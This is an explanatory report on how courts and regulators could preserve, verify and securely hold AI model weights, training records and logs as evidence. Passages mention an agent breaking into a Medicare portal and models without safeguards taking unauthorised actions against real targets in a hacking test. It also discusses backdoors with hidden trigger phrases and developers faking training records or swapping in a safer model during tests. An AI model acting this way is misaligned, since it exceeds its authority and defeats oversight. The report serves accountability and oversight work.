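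An agent's next step depends on what its last command returned, and the websites and databases it used will have changed. The expert replaying its actions should therefore give it the recorded responses. The expert should also keep it disconnected from the live systems, because an agent faithfully replaying the Medicare incident might break into the portal again.

### How close a match is close enough?

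A preserved file's hash must be identical to the original's. When a model's outputs are compared instead, the percentage of matching tokens is almost useless by itself. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, honest copies matched on more than 98% of tokens, but slightly altered copies often matched on more than 95%. Expert testimony that 97% of tokens matched would therefore give a court little help in deciding whether the preserved model was the right one.

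A more defensible method is to run the preserved model many times under the original conditions, measure how much the outputs vary, and set a threshold before looking at the disputed output. The expert can then tell the court how often the right model would fail the test. Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of samples from a correctly run model would fail. That may be reasonable for one test, but an investigator who ran 50 independent tests on the right models would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, so a regulator that screens many developers would need a stricter threshold.

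The expert should also use the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted several types of chip as legitimate, the normal variation for the largest model became so wide that their standard test could no longer reliably detect a small increase in the model's randomness setting. With matching equipment, the test could detect the increase from only a few thousand tokens.

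A clear failure is stronger evidence than a pass. It means the preserved model, run with the recorded settings, did not produce the text, so either the model or the records are wrong. A pass means only that the model is consistent with the text and that the alterations the test can detect are unlikely.

The preserved model may not need to reproduce the original answer word for word if the dispute is about what the model can do. If it gives working instructions for a forbidden weapon in 30 of 1,000 attempts, it has the forbidden ability. A thousand refusals would be harder to interpret, because they could mean that the model is harmless, that it is the wrong model, or that the expert is missing part of the original prompt.

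### Did the developer train it as the records say?

Some red lines concern training itself, such as a cap on computation or a ban on certain data. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a three-part method for checking compliance with rules like these. Scher and Thiergart build on it, as do Baker and colleagues.

The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains a series of checkpoints and everything needed to repeat the steps between them, including the data, settings and random seeds. During training, the chips occasionally record the part of the model in their memory, or a hash of it, and ideally sign the record. Later, an inspector picks some segments of the run at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether it produces the next checkpoint. This takes far less computing power than repeating the whole run. The chips' records make it harder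 to submit a transcript of a different run, because its checkpoints would not match those records.

Scher and Thiergart rate these methods and some related ones as follows.

| Method | Feasibility | Time to design and put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Proving that the starting weights were random | High | Under 1 year |
| Snapshots of weights logged by chips | Medium | 1–5 years |
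| Re-running parts of the training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Proving that no other transcript fits the snapshots | Medium | 1–3 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust to do the re-running | Medium | 1–6 years |

"High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts working together could probably achieve in a year. They made these estimates in 2024, with low confidence in most of them. They also assumed political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the work could take much longer in practice.

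According to Baker and colleagues, a transcript has to pass two tests. Repeating the declared steps must give the declared results, and it must be infeasible to produce such a transcript without doing the training. The second is much harder to establish. A developer might join the records of two runs, choose starting weights that lead to the result it wants, or write "training" code that copies in weights it prepared earlier. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to know that a transcript is the only one that fits.

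Inspectors have partial defences against fake training runs. They can require random starting weights and a random data order, which makes it much harder to steer a fake run towards a chosen result. They can also look for sudden jumps in the weights and check that each checkpoint has memorised the data it was just trained on, as real checkpoints usually have. But researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. A random order is also impossible when the model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

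The inspector's choice of segments must be unpredictable. In *SciCheck* (2026), a developer puts the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the training data) into a hash tree and records the root on a public ledger. The system then picks the segments using a random number generated after the root is recorded. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which saves a lot of storage. Large language models often see most of their data only once, so their developers would need to record roots more than once an epoch. They would also have to stop deleting the other segments as soon as they expected a lawsuit.

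Random checks are good at detecting widespread falsification in a training run, but they usually miss a rare false segment. Checking 30 segments at random will find a false one about 96% of the time if 10% of the run's segments are false, but only 0.3% of the time if one in 10,000 is. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, to catch places where a developer has joined two runs.

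An expert can repeat a segment only if the developer has saved more than the weights. *OVIG* (2026) includes the optimizer state in each saved point, which is any running totals the training software uses to decide how far to move each weight. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists what a developer can publish about a run without revealing its contents, including hashes of the data, the starting weights and the finished model. A developer could lodge the hashes of the data and starting weights before training begins.

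Rounding affects repeated training as it does repeated answers, so repeating a segment of training will usually give a result close to the next checkpoint but not identical to it. *SciCheck* measures how far the repeated segment ends from the recorded result and divides this by how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 100 units and the repeat finished 2 units away, the error is 2%. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how much honest repeats of that kind of training differ. The inspector can still use a hash to confirm that a saved checkpoint is the one a chip recorded, but an approximate repeat will never match that hash.

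A training run can be repeated exactly if the developer plans for it. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.61-billion-parameter model whose pretraining (the main phase of training) anyone can check step by step. Their software fixes the order of every sum, so an ordinary computer can repeat a step first run on the original cluster and get exactly the same numbers. They published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Many volunteers could together check the whole run by each repeating a few steps.

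Donaghy and colleagues put the cost at about five times that of ordinary optimised training. At that rate, a $200 million run would cost $1 billion, which few frontier developers would accept unless a law required it. Their model is also tiny by frontier standards. Nobody can add this property to a model after training it.

For the frontier models of 2026, an expert could probably repeat the training only approximately, and only if the developer had kept enough checkpoints and data. That might be good enough for a dispute about a cap on computation, because a developer that greatly exceeded the cap would have to misreport a large part of the run. It would be much weaker evidence that nobody had planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can create one, and the effect of those points could easily be too small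 to distinguish from the 2% error.

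## Who can hold the copy without making theft more likely?

A custodian may have to keep a preserved copy of a model for years, and a thief could steal it. Many of the safeguards on a commercial model are programs separate from the weights file that read prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic, for example, offers the same weights under two names. Claude Mythos 5 goes only to invited customers, while the generally available Claude Fable 5 has broader blocking filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's own document. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can usually undo that with a little extra training.

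A thief also avoids most of the cost of building a model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

A model without its safeguards can be dangerous even when nobody means harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models that had internet access but not their usual safeguards. In ten of those runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

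How much a preserved copy adds to the risk of theft depends on what would otherwise have happened to the model. A popular model already sits on servers in many data centres, so one more copy in a safe adds little risk. But if the developer would have deleted the model, all of the remaining risk comes from the preserved copy. Many suspect models could be ones that would otherwise have been deleted. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, argues that the most dangerous models are probably those that companies use only internally, such as versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave.

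### What it takes to protect weights

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and defined five security levels based on which attackers a system at each level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who opened the files |
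| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence |

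One of the 38 methods of stealing weights is to find an additional, less secure copy. RAND warns that if such a copy exists, thieves can still take the weights, however good the rest of the security is. A preservation order could easily create a copy like this.

No leading developer appears to claim SL5, and in 2024 RAND judged it impossible to achieve. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier blog post, reports that Google DeepMind claimed only SL2 and that xAI claimed it could stop a "motivated non-state actor", which the blogger finds very implausible.

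In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it aims to protect its most capable models against most non-state attackers. This aim does not cover state hackers with advanced methods or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. According to the blogger's summary, the August report adds that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

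Developers are trying to improve their security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced a six-week delay to its next model to work on safety and security, and that it may extend the delay in January. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach the top security level.

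A new custodian therefore needs about SL3 security to match a developer, and preferably more, because a state might try to steal a model that crossed a red line.

### Could a court registry or a treaty secretariat do it?

A custodian can isolate a copy better than a developer can, because sealed evidence has no users. RAND points out that commercial models normally have to be online, which limits how well a company can isolate them. A court can put an encrypted drive in a safe, where no hacker can reach it over the internet.

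But a drive is easy to carry, so the safety of an offline copy depends mostly on the building and the people in it. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so that stealing several terabytes would take longer and be easier to notice. At ten megabits per second, for example, sending out two terabytes would take more than 18 days, while a clerk could carry the same file out on a drive in a minute.

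The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what it would take to stop a state from stealing the copy. It assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It calls for staff who have passed deep background checks, a rule that nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone, shielded equipment racks, and buildings based on the US standard for storing secret intelligence. The group behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and warns that nobody can add these features at short notice.

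An ordinary court registry falls far short of SL5, even with the precautions the US federal courts adopted in January 2021. After a major hack of software used across the US government, they began taking their most sensitive filings only on paper or on a secure device, and storing them on stand-alone computers. Judges could instead keep the copy in a government facility. In American espionage trials, specially cleared security officers already arrange storage for the classified evidence.

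A treaty secretariat would also be a target. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The boot of their car contained equipment for hacking the organisation's Wi-Fi. A secretariat that held a dangerous model could expect similar attempts. It would also depend on its host country for police protection, so the other members would have to trust that country not to take the model.

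National governments have more secure storage, but they may want to use the model themselves. An intelligence agency that stored a powerful hacking model for a court would be tempted to run it, so the court would need some way to stop the agency from opening the copy.

### What software escrow can and can't do

Companies have used software escrow for decades to protect themselves in case a supplier goes bankrupt and leaves nobody able to maintain a program they depend on. The supplier deposits the program's source code with a commercial escrow agent under a three-way contract. If the supplier fails or stops supporting the program, the customer asks the agent for the code. The agent notifies the supplier, which usually has a short period to object. If the supplier objects, the agent normally keeps the code until an arbitrator or a court decides who is right.

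A court could borrow the neutral holder, the written release conditions and the procedure for objections from escrow, but most of the rest would need changing. An escrow agent eventually hands the customer a copy, whereas a court would want experts to test the model without taking a copy away, so the agent would need a secure room with enough AI chips to run it. Suppliers also update their deposits, and some contracts let the agent discard older versions, which the court may need. The parties can normally end the contract by agreement, or let it lapse by not paying, so a court order would have to override those terms.

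The agent also cannot easily verify what it has received. The simplest check confirms only that the files are readable. A thorough check of ordinary software involves building the program from its source code, but the equivalent for a model is running it, which requires decrypting the weights.

Security is the most serious problem with escrow agents. They mostly protect business software, which is worth far less to a foreign intelligence service than a frontier model. An agent that held models from several developers would be a more valuable target than any one of those developers. Its contract would probably also cap its liability far below the damage a theft could cause.

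The deposit should be as small as possible. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that know-how, unlike weights, generally can't be isolated as a single digital object. A court should store the weights apart from the developer's training code, settings and research notes, because a thief who found them together would get both the model and help with building the next one.

### Splitting the key

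The custodian of an encrypted file doesn't need the key to store it, and a thief who takes the file without the key can't use it. No one person needs to have the whole key either. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, but any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

Suppose any three of five holders should be able to open the copy, and the key is 7. A program picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and forms the curve *f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*². Each holder gets the curve's value at a different point from *x* = 1 to *x* = 5. These values are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can find the key, which is the curve's value at *x* = 0. The first three can calculate it as 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two holders can't, because curves of this type through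 two points can have any value at zero. Real systems use very large keys and a form of arithmetic that keeps only remainders, so that two holders learn nothing about the key from their shares.

Say that the five holders are a court, a regulator, the developer, an escrow agent and somebody chosen by the accuser.

- **A hacker copies the regulator's share.** The hacker still needs two more shares and the encrypted file. If the holders notice, they can issue new shares and destroy the old ones, which makes the stolen share useless.
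- **The developer refuses to supply its share**, perhaps because it expects the tests to go badly. Any three of the other four holders can open the copy without it.
- **A government forces the escrow agent to hand over its share.** If the same government hacked the regulator, it now has two shares and is one short.

All three could happen in the same case. The court could still open the copy with its own share, the accuser's and either the regulator's or the escrow agent's. But if the hacker also deleted the regulator's share and the government confiscated the agent's, only two usable shares would remain. That would prevent theft of the model, but it would also prevent testing unless the developer changed its mind. Each holder should therefore keep a backup of its share, although a thief could steal the backup too.

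Requiring more shares to reconstruct the copy makes theft less likely, but makes it more likely that the court can't recover the copy. The results below assume that holders fail independently, and that each has a 10% chance of losing its share to the same thief and a separate 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to supply it when the court asks.

| Shares needed | Chance that the thief gets enough | Chance that the court can't open the copy |
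|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The 10% is invented, but three of five would be a good compromise for a wide range of values. The holders' independence matters more. If all five bought the same device, and it had a 2% chance of a flaw that exposed every share, the thief's chance of success would rise from 0.9% to about 2.8%. The holders should use different equipment, and no government should have power over more than two of them.

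Splitting the key doesn't protect the model when someone creates or uses the key. Whoever creates it could secretly keep a copy, so a device should generate the key, split it and erase it in front of witnesses from both sides. To test the model, the holders have to combine their shares and decrypt the weights on a working computer. Baker and colleagues suggest using small computing clusters that both sides physically secure together, but Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that rival states both trust "a tall order".

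RAND's strictest level also rules out "key retrieval systems", which arguably include split keys. Any copy that a court can open will have some weakness of this kind.

### Comparing the arrangements

Nobody appears to have tried any of these arrangements on a frontier model in a dispute, so the ratings below are judgements.

| Arrangement | Theft risk | Tampering risk | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
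| Sealed storage at the developer | Adds the least, if the developer's own security is good | High, because the suspect controls the building | Low | Hours |
| Commercial escrow agent | High if the agent can open the copy | Low after the deposit, but the developer may deposit the wrong file | Moderate | Days to weeks |
| Government or international custodian | Low in a top secret facility, high in an ordinary office; the custodian may misuse the model | Low if the custodian has no stake in the case | High | Days if the facility exists, years if it doesn't |
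| Encrypted copy with a split key | Low until the holders open it | Low, if several places store the encrypted file | Moderate | Days if the holders are ready, weeks otherwise |

Only the developer can act within hours, so preservation will probably begin with the developer. The split key protects best against theft and tampering, and it makes the choice of custodian less important because an escrow agent that can't open the file poses much less risk, and a government that can't open it can't secretly run the model. Spare copies of the encrypted file are also cheap. Baker and colleagues cite a $90 price for a two-terabyte drive, which is about enough for one large set of weights.

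Encrypted copies still need guarding, because a thief could keep one for years, hoping to get the key or find a flaw in the encryption.

### Why move the copy at all?

A developer could argue that it should keep the weights where they are and lodge only their hash with a court. The hash is useless to a thief and takes very little time to lodge.

Recent experience supports the developer's worry about outsiders. In 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to gain access to several of its models. They had access to one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and then cut off access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but the incident shows that a company's partners may be less careful than the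 company itself.

There is also a legal argument for leaving the sealed copy with the developer. California's SB 53 counts a developer's "storage" of a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic (2026) has proposed using the same definition more widely. A developer that keeps the copy remains responsible for it under SB 53, but the law would not obviously cover a court registry, which isn't a developer.

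The accuser would reply that the suspect still controls the evidence. A hash can prove that a file has changed, but it can't restore a deleted model. The developer's own building isn't always secure either. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

The developer has the better argument for holding the copy itself when it still sells the model, because it would lose a great deal by deleting it. The argument is much weaker for an experimental model that nobody outside the company has seen, because the developer would lose little by deleting it. For a model like that, a court should want at least one encrypted copy outside the developer's control. The developer objects to moving the weights mostly because somebody else could read them, and encryption addresses that concern.

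The risk of theft grows the longer a copy is kept, whoever holds it. If a site has a 2% chance of a theft each year, the chance over five years is almost 10%. For stored prompts and training data, Baker and colleagues suggest retention periods as short as a few days when checks find nothing wrong. A disputed model would need to be kept longer, but the same reasoning favours testing it early and deleting the extra copy as soon as the case allows.

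### When the weights are already public

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model after its developer publishes the weights. Theft is then no longer a concern, so a court registry, a university library or the accuser can keep a copy. The court should still download the files quickly and record their hash, because the developer may replace them with a new version under the same name.

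A public copy may not settle the case, however, because the developer may have run a different version on its own servers or given the model unpublished tools and instructions. The earlier checkpoints and the logs usually remain private, so the court would still have to protect them.

### When the suspect is a state

A state can order a developer on its territory to open a vault, and it can replace the guards. If that state is the suspect, a sealed copy stored at the developer is therefore under the suspect's control, as is a copy held by the state's own government. Commercial escrow agents in the same country would also have to obey the state.

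The suspect would see moving the copy abroad as handing a valuable weapon to its rivals, and it might be right. A rival could even make a false accusation to get the weights out of the country, so the accuser should never have custody of the copy or enough shares to open it.

Splitting the key can't fully resolve this, however many shares are issued or required to open the copy. If the other holders can open it without the suspect's share, the suspect has to trust them not to do so secretly. If they need that share, the suspect can block the tests. A state that takes theft seriously would probably insist on a veto, and might accept in return that the adjudicator could hold a refusal against it.

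The state could also keep the weights in a data centre at home, with strong security to stop the weights from leaving and foreign inspectors watching closely. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising for monitoring models in use, and it could also work for a preserved model. The inspectors would need to be there before the accusation, and they could report a deletion but probably not prevent it. An encrypted copy in a neutral country would at least survive the deletion.

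## Does preservation expose trade secrets?

A preservation order reveals no trade secrets until a judge lets someone inspect the evidence, although a developer that receives one will probably object that it endangers its secrets. Encrypted weights can sit on a drive for three years without rivals learning anything from them, unless someone steals them. The court can decide later who may inspect the evidence, after hearing both sides. OpenAI had a duty to keep its ChatGPT logs long before January 2026, when a judge upheld the order to produce 20 million of them, as Data Privacy and Security Insider reports.

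The paperwork for a preservation order can reveal a little about the model. The order has to identify the files, and a sworn inventory would probably list their sizes. Developers often store each weight in two bytes, so a rival that saw a two-terabyte file listed could guess that the model has about a trillion weights. Checkpoint dates would show roughly how long the training run lasted. This is another reason to give the inventory to the court and not to the developer's opponent.

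### What a rival could learn

| Evidence | What a rival could learn from it | What the rival would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything the model can do, because the rival could run it; also the number and size of its layers | The method of training it |
| Checkpoints | When each ability appeared and what each stage of training changed | The data, and the reasons for the developer's choices |
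| Training records | The recipe, including data sources, settings and experiments that failed | The model itself |
| Logs of use | Customers' prompts, hidden instructions and the ways people use the product | Most of how the model works |

A rival with little money would want the weights, to avoid the cost of training. A rich one might prefer the training records, so that it could apply the methods to its own larger models and learn from the failed experiments what not to try. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a law firm's commentary, reports that when xAI sued OpenAI over the alleged theft of its secrets, it named the full source code and architecture of its Grok model, including training and fine-tuning.

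Rivals can already learn some of what a model's weights contain by using the product. In distillation, a company sends another company's model many carefully designed questions and trains its own model on the answers. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out that this requires only access to the model's API. An expert who puts a few thousand questions to a model already on sale therefore exposes very little. Questioning an unreleased model could expose more, because rivals have no other way to get its answers.

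### Secure rooms

American courts usually protect trade secrets with a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and how they may use it. In the New York Times litigation, the court let the plaintiffs examine ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection, according to *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise.

The training data had separate rules, which the parties negotiated and Wang approved in October 2024. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024) required the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts to inspect the data at OpenAI's San Francisco offices or another secure place OpenAI chose. They had to give five days' notice, show photo identification and sign a log. They worked on a laptop that could connect to the computer holding the data but not to unauthorised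 machines. They could not bring in phones, and could take notes but not copy any data into them. OpenAI could watch from outside the room to check that nobody was copying. To take an extract away, they had to ask OpenAI, which had seven business days to produce it or object. Microsoft accepted almost identical terms for its own data in a second *Stipulation and Order* on training data (2025).

Another agreement kept confidential documents away from people who might use them commercially. Under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025), a party could name up to five in-house lawyers to see its opponent's most sensitive ordinary documents, provided those lawyers had no part in competitive or editorial decisions. Microsoft made an exception for four people at the Times, including its publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, as long as the documents weren't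 about licensing deals, presumably because it did not expect the Times to build a rival model. Two AI developers suing each other would be unlikely to agree to the same exception.

In a joint letter with OpenAI, The New York Times and Daily News (2024) told Wang that nearly a dozen disruptions had interrupted the first week of inspecting OpenAI's training data, and that their lawyers and experts had already spent 27 person-days on the inspection. OpenAI answered that it had built a dedicated system for searching several hundred terabytes of text, and that the plaintiffs' consultants had overwhelmed it with malformed searches. The plaintiffs had still found millions of their works in the data.

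The plaintiffs then lost some of their work, which was stored on OpenAI's system, and had to recreate it. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested and denied that any files were permanently lost, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*.

The Southern District of New York's *Stipulated Source Code Protocol* (2026), a newer agreement in a copyright case against the AI search company Perplexity, bars the code's owner from reviewing, altering or deleting the files that the inspectors' tools create. The inspection takes place at the office of the owner's lawyers, on two computers with no network connection. Up to six outside experts may take part, twice the limit in the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) for the authors' cases against OpenAI.

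The Perplexity protocol also forbids anyone to use the code in another dispute. That is reasonable in a copyright case, but an expert who found evidence that a company had crossed a red line could not use the code to prove it elsewhere. To let such evidence reach a regulator, a court would have to write an exception.

These rules would need adapting for weights. The Perplexity protocol's definition of source code includes configuration files for training models but does not list weights. The protocol also limits printouts to 25 consecutive pages, which is sensible for code that people can read, but an expert could learn almost nothing from a printed page of weights. The expert has to run the model, so the secure room would need AI chips, and the court would have to limit what the expert may do with the model rather than how many pages the expert may print.

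### *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *X Corp. v. Apple*

The rules that protect trade secrets in a secure room can also make the evidence hard to use. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors in California sued over the books in OpenAI's training data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that their lawyers first inspected the data in a secure room, on a computer isolated from other networks. Futurism adds that they could take notes but not copies. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that English Colang, one of the datasets used to train GPT-4, was apparently difficult to navigate under these rules, so the authors asked for the whole dataset.

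OpenAI offered only the documents in the dataset that were 20,000 words or longer, which would have included a complete novel but not a web page containing one chapter. It argued that handing over everything would be burdensome and would move the data to a less secure system. In late January 2025, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered OpenAI to produce the entire dataset, Bloomberg Law reported. Debevoise explains that he let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications out of the public record, and told the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal. Because the protocol is sealed, it is hard for anyone outside the case to judge whether it was good enough.

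A judge in the same district took a similar view in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case brought by authors. Meta denied that the datasets it used to fine-tune its Llama models contained their books. The judge reasoned that the authors could not prove otherwise "because they don't have them" and only had to show that looking was worthwhile (eDiscovery Today, *Request for AI Training Data*, 2025). He still refused them the raw data because producing so much of it would be too burdensome.

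The court in *X Corp. v. Apple* reached the opposite result. X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, alleging that the deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone unlawfully shut out Grok. They wanted OpenAI's source code to rebut any claim that adding Grok would have been technically impossible. OpenAI had already handed over technical information about the relevant interfaces, and it offered to give up any impossibility argument that depended on its code.

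Magistrate Judge Hal Ray's *Order* (2026) refused the request on 22 January. Ray found that the code was not relevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. He wrote that even if it had been relevant, X and xAI would first have to show that they had tried to get the information they needed without the code, and they hadn't. He also remarked that the code "certainly would be of great interest" to X and xAI.

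The rulings are fairly consistent. The training data was central to the authors' claims, while OpenAI's code was at best a side issue in a dispute about a phone, and the party requesting it was a direct competitor. By this reasoning, an accuser who says a model can help build a weapon has a strong case for testing the weights, because the whole dispute is about the model's abilities. An accuser who says an agent broke into a server should probably start with the logs.

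Ray's requirement makes early preservation more important, because trying less sensitive sources first can take months and a developer could delete the model in the meantime. If a preservation order is already in force, the judge can be cautious about access with less risk of losing the model.

An offer like OpenAI's to drop an argument would be less useful in a red-line case. To keep experts from inspecting the weights, a developer might concede that its model had a forbidden ability. The concession could settle a claim for damages, but a regulator would still need to know how strong the ability was and whether later models shared it.

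At least one US discovery ruling has now named model weights. In August 2026, Midjourney, an image generator that Disney and other studios are suing, won part of a request for information about the studios' own AI. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, quotes the ruling as covering documents sufficient to show how the studios developed or trained certain consumer products, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights". A company can usually satisfy an order for documents "sufficient to show" something by producing a few that establish it, so the studios could probably describe their models without handing over any weights.

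### When secrecy hides the misuse

A developer can also use secrecy to hide what it took from someone else. Sarah Tishler, writing for Beck Reed Riden, argues that a plaintiff may need deep access to the defendant's systems, training data, weights and development history to show that stolen code contributed to a model's abilities. But the plaintiff normally has to make a plausible case before a court will grant that access.

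xAI ran into a version of this problem. Its lawyers argued that they would have no evidence of OpenAI urging employees to take secrets until they could see OpenAI's documents, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again on 15 June, the second time without permission to amend, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. The case is an imperfect example, because Lin's main objection was that nothing connected OpenAI to the employees' copying. The court never reached the question of what was inside OpenAI's models.

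Plaintiffs can sometimes base their arguments on what they can observe of a defendant's product from the outside. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive of taking its code to a competitor, AllRide. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities AllRide showed in public ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof. The judge found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction. Tishler warns that such arguments are harder to make about AI models, because developers release new abilities all the time.

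Even full access to the weights might not settle a dispute like xAI's. Weights rarely show which code a developer used to train them, so the training records and engineers' messages would be better evidence. In *WeRide*, the judge later ruled against AllRide without a trial because the company had destroyed evidence, including emails that an automatic setting kept deleting after the lawsuit began. Tishler advises plaintiffs to demand preservation when they sue or earlier. The demand doesn't reveal the defendant's secrets, and without it there may be nothing left to inspect if the case proceeds.

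### Letting someone look without telling a rival

Courts and regulators can limit what an inspection reveals, but most of the limits make its result less reliable.

The usual compromise is to let each side's outside experts examine the preserved material but keep the companies' own staff out. This gives the most reliable results, because the experts can check each other's tests and the judge hears where they disagree. But an expert cannot forget a clever training method, and may later advise a rival. In patent cases, judges sometimes bar people who have seen an opponent's secrets from drafting patents in the same field for a year or two. A similar ban on working for other AI developers would reduce this risk, but it would also deter many of the best experts, because those developers provide so much of the work in the field.

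Alternatively, a court can appoint one neutral expert, as Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows in the United States. The expert gets full access to the model, but the accuser learns only the expert's answers to set questions, such as whether a particular version gives working instructions for a weapon in at least 1% of attempts.

The neutral expert's answer can be correct and still misleading. If the model shows the ability only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, an expert who doesn't know the phrase may truthfully answer no. The accuser's own expert, who could follow up every odd result, would have a better chance of finding the ability. The court could reduce this risk by letting both sides send the neutral expert secret test prompts. It should also keep the complete record of the tests so that a second expert can check them.

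Running the tests on the developer's machines exposes the least trade secret information, because the weights never leave, but it also makes cheating easiest. The developer might recognise the test prompts and send them to a safer model, and it can learn what the accuser suspects by watching the questions. An expert would need independent proof of which weights the machines had loaded. Without it, a finding that the model is harmless would be weak evidence, although a finding that it is dangerous would still be convincing.

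Regulators can often inspect material without any of these arrangements, because the law already requires them to keep it confidential. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. The authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must secure what they receive. This duty of confidentiality does not stop them from exchanging information with one another or issuing warnings, or override obligations to provide information under national criminal law.

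A regulator bound by a duty of confidentiality can test a model without giving an accuser or a rival access to it, but outsiders then have to trust the regulator's conclusion. A family harmed by the model might learn that the Commission found no breach but not how it ran the tests. The duty also doesn't stop hackers, so a regulator with poor security would do better to test the weights where they are already stored.

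Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. If the Commission finished its evaluation and deleted its copy of a model, private litigants could lose evidence they needed. The Commission should therefore check for pending cases before deleting anything.

### When a government refuses

A government may claim that a model is a state secret and refuse to let anyone inspect it. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission would have no right to inspect them and could not use Article 78 to reassure a defence ministry.

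The leading American case on state secrets is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A bomber crashed in 1948 during a test of secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, so the trial judge treated the government's negligence as proved. The Supreme Court reversed without reading the report, holding that a valid claim of state secrecy defeats even a strong need for the evidence. The widows would have to prove negligence some other way.

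In some British civil cases, the judge can examine secret evidence in a closed hearing. A security-cleared lawyer represents the excluded party's interests but generally can't discuss the evidence with that party after seeing it. This procedure could work for a secret model if the judge also had a cleared technical expert.

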